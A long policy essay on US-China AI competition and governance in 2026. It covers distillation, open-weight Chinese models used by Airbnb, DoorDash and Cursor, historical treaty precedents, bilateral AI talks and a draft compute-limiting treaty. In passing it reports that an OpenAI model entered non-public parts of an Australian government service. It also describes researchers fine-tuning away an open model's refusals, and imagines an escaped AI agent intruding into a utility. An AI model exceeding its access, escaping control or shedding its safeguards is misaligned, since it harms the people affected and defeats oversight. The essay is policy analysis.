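In September Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese companies whose distillation crossed into theft of intellectual property, KEYT reports. The United States sanctioned five Chinese entities on 19 October, but not for distillation. Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) links them to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing trade secrets. They were his start-up, a Beijing venture capital firm that had funded it, and three of that firm's investment vehicles.

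Ding had copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions could hurt a young company that needs foreign money, but they do not cover any of the six developers accused of distillation.

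China's commerce ministry protested the next day against both these sanctions and a ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies. A ministry spokesperson attributed the Chinese AI industry's rise to basic research and sustained investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). No sanctions specifically for distillation seem to have followed Bessent's threat.

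The government has relied instead on American companies to protect themselves. The security agencies advised them to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. The last measure would be risky if a company mistook an honest customer for a copier. Chinese developers can also buy access through proxy sellers known as "transfer stations", so a buyer whose account is closed may return under another name. A rule requiring AI companies to verify their customers would be within American jurisdiction, but it would burden every legitimate user and be only as effective as the identity checks.

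### Chinese models inside American companies

Abilities also flow into the United States, in the form of open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published an investigation of three American companies that use them. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the companies disclosed:

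- Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an outside developer recognised it.
- DoorDash has put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use.

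Chinese models also made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading open-model repository. The chairmen found that companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed models.

No American agency had licensed or tested these models before they arrived, and they were built under Chinese rules, which contain little about how laboratories train models. If Congress required safety tests only for models developed in America, Airbnb could still use Qwen without those tests. But a rule about how companies may use AI would cover Airbnb whichever model it chose. The argument that foreign developers escape domestic law is therefore much stronger for rules about training than for rules about use.

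Some models could also do harm if used by people who ignore rules. The chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's developer had judged it too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Zhipu's model normally refused about 95 percent of harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can continue training them, and researchers did so for an estimated $4,400, cutting the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 percent.

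The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports their comparison, because the company said it could take up to six months to replace a model embedded in a larger system but could move most other uses almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so they are not yet funding a Chinese developer's next model. Still, the chairmen note that new licences require some large users to negotiate terms, and Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its best models.

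### What governments can restrict after publication

A developer that has published a model's weights can delete its own copy and take down the download page, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. Those copies run without connecting to the developer's servers. Users can rename the model, retrain it or combine it with another, and a company that buys the resulting product may not know where the model came from.

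Governments have more control over large organisations that use the weights, and their most direct power is over their own purchases. The Department of Homeland Security ordered 102 civilian agencies to stop buying and remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' software built on them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the order dates from late July but became public only in October. There is no public evidence that any agency was using DeepSeek. Private companies and individuals may still use it.

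The House chairmen would extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models, to federal contract work and to high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists two further proposals that would make such a ban easier to enforce: a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Without such measures, a contractor could break the rule unknowingly, as a Cursor customer might have done before the outside developer's discovery.

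Governments could also restrict hosting, at least for the largest models. Loading Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would alone fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200s. Most businesses would rent such hardware from a cloud company, which a government could forbid to offer the model. But a model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. Hosting rules would therefore do little to stop a criminal with a small model or a foreign army with its own data centre.

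### How copying and publication change the rivalry

Distillation and open publication can together defeat a restriction that might have survived either one alone. Suppose an American company sells a model only through an API, with safeguards and checks on its customers, and a Chinese laboratory copies some of the model's abilities and publishes the resulting weights. Everyone, including Americans, can then use those abilities without the original safeguards. Composer 2 may be a mild example. The security agencies accuse Moonshot of training earlier Kimi models on the outputs of American models, so some of what Anysphere downloaded from China may have originated in California.

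The same flows make Chinese developers partly dependent on American ones. If an American company delays a model's release, copiers get nothing new to work with, but the company's own researchers can keep using the model. Delaying release is therefore better than slowing research if the aim is to preserve a lead. The accusations make it more plausible that a large share of Chinese progress depends on America, but they include no figure for that share.

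Open publication also reduces Chinese laboratories' dependence on American models over time. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in *Two Loops* (2026) that cheap open models attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. A laboratory in Beijing can start from another Chinese company's published weights, and for that part of the work it doesn't need to train on an American model's outputs.

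Zhipu's quick progress in hacking suggests that withholding a model can delay others from matching it but may not stop them. Mythos Preview was not on general sale, yet Zhipu reportedly matched its hacking ability within five months. Those months gave defenders time to repair software, but the ability still became public. The security agencies allege that Zhipu had by then copied billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company that withheld Mythos Preview, its best model, could not prevent copying from a competitor. A national rule could have bound both companies, though Zhipu might still have developed the ability through its own research.

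## Two earlier cases in which one country acted first

AI rules are too new for anyone to know how rivals will respond to them over decades, but two older American restrictions have been in place that long. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, and in 1978 American agencies banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer. A treaty followed each decision. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons treaty for about twenty years, while the CFC treaty ended nearly all production of the gases. Many countries have acted first on many other problems, and these two cases are famous partly because their outcomes were so extreme. They can illustrate how one country's restraint spreads or fails to spread, but not how often it spreads.

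### Nixon's decision and a treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, without asking for anything in return. The formal order, *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*, kept chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs, but limited biological work to defensive research. American officials thought germs were a poor weapon because they act slowly and may drift back over the army that released them. The United States also gave up little because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

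Britain had proposed a treaty that would ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed this at first but changed its position in 1971. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Members may not develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but they may grow dangerous germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

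### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government had already decided to build a much larger programme by the time it signed. A secret 1971 order called for creating Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine organisation but reported to the defence ministry. The whole programme grew to include five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or harder to treat.

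*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives the fullest account of the decision. It draws on interviews with former Biopreparat staff because the official documents are still secret. In the late 1960s the older Soviet programme was producing so little that the military considered closing it. Some officials thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary, and Zilinskas suggests Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. They lost the argument to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted money for modern biology, and Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of germ warfare. Ovchinnikov reportedly said the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

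The two men could also argue that the Americans were lying. Journalists had watched the United States destroy its stocks, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former weapons laboratories being converted to cancer research. Its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Biopreparat scientists later recalled the KGB telling them in briefings that American weapons work had moved to universities and companies. A visit to one closed laboratory could not disprove that, because the United States had thousands of other laboratories.

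The United States had made the suspicion worse with a deception campaign in the late 1960s, which implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

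It is less clear that top Soviet officials were fooled. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have seen reports that the American programme had ended, and may not have passed them on. The general staff also had reasons to expand the Soviet programme regardless of what the United States did. It wanted a secret weapon and was worried about a war with China. American restraint therefore probably did not cause the Soviet expansion, but it did not prevent it either. It did end the large American programme and help to produce a ban that most countries have joined. The United States escaped the worst consequence of Soviet cheating because no war broke out in which Moscow might have used the weapons.

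### The Sverdlovsk leak and the long wait for proof

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When reports reached the West, American analysts went back over satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. According to the National Security Archive, they found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit by the defence minister. The evidence was consistent with a leak from a weapons plant, but the army might have done much the same to help contain an ordinary outbreak. American officials accused Moscow of a violation but could not prove it. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible.

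Meselson could investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility to the edge of the city, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, so the anthrax must have come through the air from the facility. At least 66 people died. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS that workers had forgotten to replace a filter, and that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown the other way.

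Western governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors rather than satellites. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had worked in it, defected in 1989, and others followed. In 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the country had run an offensive programme in violation of it. Russia promised that year to open its facilities to American and British visitors, but Zilinskas writes that its military institutes remain closed. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to saying that all the work was defensive.

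The cheating stayed hidden for so long partly because weapons plants and vaccine plants use similar equipment, and the convention gave outsiders no right to inspect them. Very few Soviet officials were cleared to know about the programme, which was even more secret than the nuclear one because it was illegal.

### From the aerosol ban to the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs rise to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Aerosol cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and in March 1978 American agencies announced a ban on nearly all aerosols containing CFCs. Sweden had announced its own ban two months earlier.

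Manufacturers switched to other propellants, some of which were cheaper, or sold pumps and roll-ons instead. Few other countries followed at first. The European Community, whose companies made large amounts of CFCs, agreed in 1980 only to cut aerosol use of the chemicals by 30 percent. World CFC production fell for several years, then rose again as companies used more CFCs in refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids. An observer in 1985 could reasonably have concluded that the American ban had not influenced the rest of the world.

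The ban and the threat of further American rules did change what American companies wanted. An environmental group had sued the government to force it to do more, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 had made the danger harder to dismiss. In 1986 the main industry association supported an international limit. Its members would have preferred no new rules, but if there were to be rules, they did not want to be the only ones bound by them. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it could develop substitutes for the remaining uses in about five years if regulation guaranteed a market for them.

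The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required its members to cut CFC production and use roughly in half by 1999. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, from 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for the rest. Two provisions encouraged others to join:

- Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol, nor import refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. An outsider could escape these limits by showing that it was keeping the rules anyway.
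- Poorer members had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for new equipment. It began with $160 million for three years, and would get another $80 million if China and India joined. Both did within two years.

The trade limits changed the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, in which a country scores 3 if both countries show restraint and 4 if only the other does. A penalty of more than one point makes a lone holdout worse off than if it joined. But only members impose the penalty, so if the other country also stays out, the holdout still scores 2, compared with 1 for showing restraint alone. The protocol therefore needed enough large markets to join at the start, and each new member increased the penalty for staying out.

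Every country has since ratified the protocol, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) notes. The head of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) said in September 2026 that the ozone layer had been recovering since 2000 and should recover fully within decades, Xinhua reported. China's environment ministry says the country has phased out about 720,000 tonnes of ozone-destroying substances in total, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency.

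### How air measurements exposed new CFC-11

The protocol faced its hardest test in 2018, after the ban was complete. Scientists led by Stephen Montzka of America's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected, which meant someone was releasing more of it. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* puts the increase in emissions in 2014–2016 at more than 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent above the average for 2002–2012.

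Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the global increase to eastern China. Stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island sample the air frequently. The level of CFC-11 jumped when the wind had crossed a source, and the researchers used weather models to work out which pattern of emissions would best explain the jumps. They found that eastern China released 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, and most of it came from around two provinces, Shandong and Hebei.

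The measurements located the emissions but could not identify the companies responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had gone to China in 2018 and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by makers of insulating foam, as it describes in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. The Chinese government then cracked down on production, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*.

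Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 below their 2014–2017 level and slightly below their level before the rise. Exposure probably caused much of the decline, though perhaps not all of it. Emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had started to fall a year or two earlier, which suggests that some factories were already cutting production around the time Montzka's team published. The foam those factories had made will keep leaking the gas for decades.

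Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* that China's emissions of another banned gas have continued to fall. But many regions have no monitoring stations nearby, so Rigby and colleagues could not tell where the rest of the global increase came from. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing.

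The protocol also exempts ozone-destroying substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals. Its negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) projects that 3.6 percent will escape for the rest of the century. That would delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years (summarised in the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*). An exemption that looks harmless when a treaty is signed can matter a great deal later, which is a reason to look carefully at exemptions for AI research and unreleased models.

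### Where frontier AI fits

Five differences help to explain why one treaty worked so much better than the other.

| | Biological weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Nuclear weapons, for deterrence | Other gases, pumps and new refrigerants | Older or specialised models, for some uses |
| Visibility of violations | Very low | High near a monitoring station | High for large data centres, low for what they run |
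| Military value | Low to Washington, high to Soviet planners | Small | High, but its size is disputed |
| Penalty for staying out | None | Loss of trade | No treaty yet; chips and market access could serve |
| Producers | A few governments | A few dozen companies | A handful of leading companies, with others months behind |

CFCs had substitutes, so people who gave them up still had refrigeration and deodorant. Many businesses could likewise manage with last year's AI model, as the demand for free Chinese models suggests. But a company or army that wants to be ahead of its rivals has no substitute for the most capable model. It would give up less under pacing than under a ban, since it would get the model later instead of never.

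The largest AI projects are easier to find than a germ laboratory, because a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity and its buildings and power lines show up on satellite images. But DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 chips, which would fit in an ordinary data centre. From outside, a data centre used to train a forbidden model also looks like one used to answer customers' questions, much as Biopreparat's plants looked like drug factories. A training run releases nothing into the air that a monitoring station could detect, so proposed AI treaties would rely on inspections and on hardware that reports its own use.

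**Military value.** Armed forces used some CFCs, for instance to clean electronics, but generals did not expect CFCs to win a war. Amodei and the Trump administration both expect AI to matter enormously in war. Bauschard is less sure that having the best model brings victory. The Soviet case suggests that such doubts may do little to restrain development. Some Soviet officers thought biological weapons were useless, but the programme grew anyway because more influential people believed in the weapons and feared that the Americans believed in them too.

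The United States and its allies could offer chips to countries that joined an AI agreement and refuse them to those that did not. Being refused chips would hurt China now, but less each year if Huawei's output grows. China also has a large home market and could retaliate. The Montreal Protocol combined its penalties with money and extra time to comply for poorer members, and the closest equivalent for AI would be to share chips or models. American policy is to withhold both from China, which makes it harder to offer Beijing a reason to join.

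Fewer companies build frontier models than made CFCs in 1987, and most of them answer to one of two governments. That should make an agreement easier to negotiate and police. But the number of developers may not stay small, because published weights and distillation let new ones get close to the frontier within months, whereas a new CFC producer needed a factory.

The violators of the two treaties also differed. The Chinese foam makers were private businesses breaking their own country's law, and once outsiders had published the evidence, Beijing had the power and a reason to stop them. Biopreparat belonged to the government that had signed the treaty. If a laboratory in Hangzhou secretly broke an AI agreement that Beijing wanted to preserve, exposure might stop the violation quickly. If Beijing had ordered the violation, other countries could need a defector to prove it.

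## The American and Chinese talks on AI in 2026

During 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have no AI treaty, and nothing they have announced restricts what a laboratory in either country may train, use or release.

American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping near San Francisco. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office. In November 2024 Biden and Xi did agree that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The two sides gave up little by agreeing, since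 neither military seems to have wanted a computer to make that decision, and the agreement included no way to verify compliance.

The talks resumed under Donald Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said he and Xi Jinping had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York. Xi arrived in the United States three days later.

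### The two governments' accounts

Each government published a list of results at the end of Xi's visit. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight items. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same wording on AI. Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

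The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November have much less in common. The table lists what each government has put in writing and what American officials have only said aloud.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Written; next exchange "by November 2026" | Written; next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents (September) | Written | Written |
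| Calling AI "super intelligence" (September) | Written, as a joint decision | Not in the official list, which uses "AI" |
| Comparing tests of models before release (November) | In a speech by Bessent, as an expectation | Not in the official summary |
| Keeping AI under human control (November) | In the same speech, as a subject for the dialogue | Written, as Xi's view of what both countries should do |
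| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Trump, in a television interview | Not in the official account |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent, in a television interview | Not in the official account |

The guardrails are the vaguest item. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured at least some guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global AI regulation. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, but does not report that Trump agreed.

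Bessent described the military understanding in two ways the next day, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not if a general had approved the wider operation. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments put it in writing. Even the broad version of the new understanding would restrict only how armies use AI, leaving laboratories free to develop it.

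### Whether the dialogue has met and the channel works

China's commerce ministry counts the New York talks as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the second, due in November, took place. The South Korean news agency Yonhap read the American text as meaning that the Trump–Xi meeting would itself be the second dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date. A week later, a photo caption in a Caixin column by Gilad Abiri still described the dialogue as planned for that month, and neither government appears to have reported one since. If the conversation in Shenzhen was the second dialogue, it produced no published findings.

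There is no public sign that the incident channel works yet. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to set it up, but EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Officials may have settled more than they have disclosed, since governments don't usually publicise the details of such arrangements. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Washington had first proposed alerts about incidents that affect national security. The published texts refer only to AI or "SI" incidents, which could range from a chatbot failure to an attack on a power grid.

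### What talking can do without limits on development

A channel between the two governments is most useful when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into the computers of an electricity company in Guangdong. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers and estimate a 30 percent chance that it was a deliberate attack. They believe Washington would send a warning after 80 percent of real accidents and a false one to disguise 20 percent of attacks. If a warning arrives, their estimate of the chance of an attack should fall to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.56), or about 10 percent.

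If no warning arrives, the same reasoning raises the chance to 63 percent. A channel that people expect to work can therefore make things worse when it fails. A warning also makes no difference if Beijing thinks Washington would be just as likely to send one after an attack, because the estimate then stays at 30 percent. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

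The American government can warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent only if it knows about the escape, and that depends on domestic rules. California's SB 53 generally gives a large developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. That may be quick enough for a regulator, but it is far too slow for officials trying to calm a foreign government overnight. A national law requiring laboratories to report escaped agents within about an hour would make the channel to Beijing much more useful, and it need not slow training.

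The channel also covers only the United States and China. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. An alert from Washington to Beijing would not have helped Australia.

A different use of the dialogue is to compare what each side knows about dangerous models. Bessent expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another analyst EconoTimes cites, suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. A method for detecting when a model hides its abilities might qualify, since it would help the other side find the fault without showing it how to build a stronger model. The test results would reveal more. China's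 standards committee already draws on incidents that American companies have made public, so the talks would add most if they covered findings that companies have not published.

Officials can also use the dialogue to prepare terms for a later agreement. They would have to decide what counts as an incident, which models to cover and who is responsible for a private company's actions. Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Both governments already review some models before release, though neither has a comparable procedure for models that stay inside a laboratory.

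### Whether talks only buy time

Sceptics can point out that a country loses nothing by promising to be careful. In both of the games described earlier, including the more hopeful one, a country does better if its rival shows restraint, even if it plans to race. It therefore wants the rival to believe its promises whatever it plans to do, so a sensible rival will discount them. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about games like the more hopeful one in 1990. Talks can build trust if they produce something a racing country would be reluctant to give, such as prompt notice of an embarrassing failure.

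Talks also bring prestige. Roytburg observes that Xi's language about human control lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators say Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A government under pressure to regulate could also cite the dialogue as evidence that it was already acting. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement Bessent described includes no commitment to slow development.

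China's record with crisis contacts gives sceptics another reason to doubt the AI channel. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. China might likewise refuse to use the AI channel, or suspend it, during a crisis, when both countries would need it most.

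Defenders of the talks reply that arms control between Washington and Moscow also began with communication. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship during the Six-Day War of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to the ship's aid. In 1971 the two countries agreed to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and lead to war.

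The teletype link helped to prevent misunderstandings, but it did not produce the test ban, which negotiators had been discussing since 1958. It also did not stop the build-up of weapons. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to roughly 40,000 in 1986. Washington and Moscow took eight years after setting up the link to agree on a written rule about which accidents to report. If AI keeps improving at its present speed, the Chinese and American governments will have less than eight years to define an incident before the models become far more dangerous.

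### The bargaining around the talks

Trump has repeatedly assured Americans this autumn that the talks will not lead to controls. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before he and Xi spoke at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

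Trump may be partly right about China, whose foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown that same month. But China's government says it wants the talks to go further than Trump does. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi called in October for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Wang did not say whether those rules would limit how powerful a model could be. A Chinese proposal for a numerical limit, such as a ceiling on training compute, would be much better evidence that China is willing to restrain its laboratories.

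In July, China also launched its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Roytburg reports has 29 member countries and no major Western democracies. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI and prevent a few American companies from dominating it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Members that joined to get more access to AI are unlikely to press China to limit its development. The organisation may affect American companies if its members agree on standards for the models they buy, but there are no reports that it has limited development anywhere.

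The hardest bargaining is over chips. Roytburg describes looser American controls as one of Xi's main requests in September. Washington instead tightened them, issuing its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi met Trump anyway, so the dialogue can evidently survive a new export control. But the timing gave Chinese officials a reason to suspect that Washington wants safety talks mainly to protect its lead. Bessent did little to dispel that suspicion when he said, in the interview about military AI, that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

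Scholars at Fudan University observe that trade negotiators now coordinate the AI talks, whereas diplomats and technology officials shaped the first round. They see this as an advantage because the trade teams meet often and have a stable relationship. They also expect the talks to lean towards export controls, which would let Beijing ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety. A breakdown over tariffs could also end the AI talks. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have not yet finished their tariff cuts or decided the future of their trade truce.

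## Proposals for a treaty on frontier AI and how it would be checked

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI, but it would not limit what the United States or China may train. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties promise to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe counts 21 signatories, including the whole G7, though France, Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. The United States signed on the first day, but China has not signed.

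The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one, by the EU in May 2026, and the EU is not a member state.

Even in force, the convention would not restrict most frontier development. A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, provided those activities comply with international law. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The EU AI Act has similar gaps. Parties also decide how to cover private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them. The EU said it would rely on the AI Act, so ratification added little to what European law already required.

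### A draft agreement with binding limits

The most detailed proposal for limits on training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with methods similar to today's would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while allowing people to keep using existing AI.

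The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an executive council, and other countries would join over time. A technical body would run the inspections and could adjust the limits, but either council member could veto its decisions. The limits depend on how many operations a training run uses:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
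| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's V3 used about three times the maximum, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. The last row deals with those models. Nobody can recall published weights, but a government can try to stop people from using large amounts of compute to improve them.

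Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility. It would also give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners would keep their data centres but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had witnessed its destruction. Sixteen H100s have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 253,000, and the threshold in the American rule on rented chips is 47 times higher.

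Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities continuously and could make challenge inspections, which are visits to places where a country suspects cheating. The executive council would have to approve these visits, and the draft elsewhere requires the council to act by consensus. If that rule covered challenge inspections, either superpower could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it.

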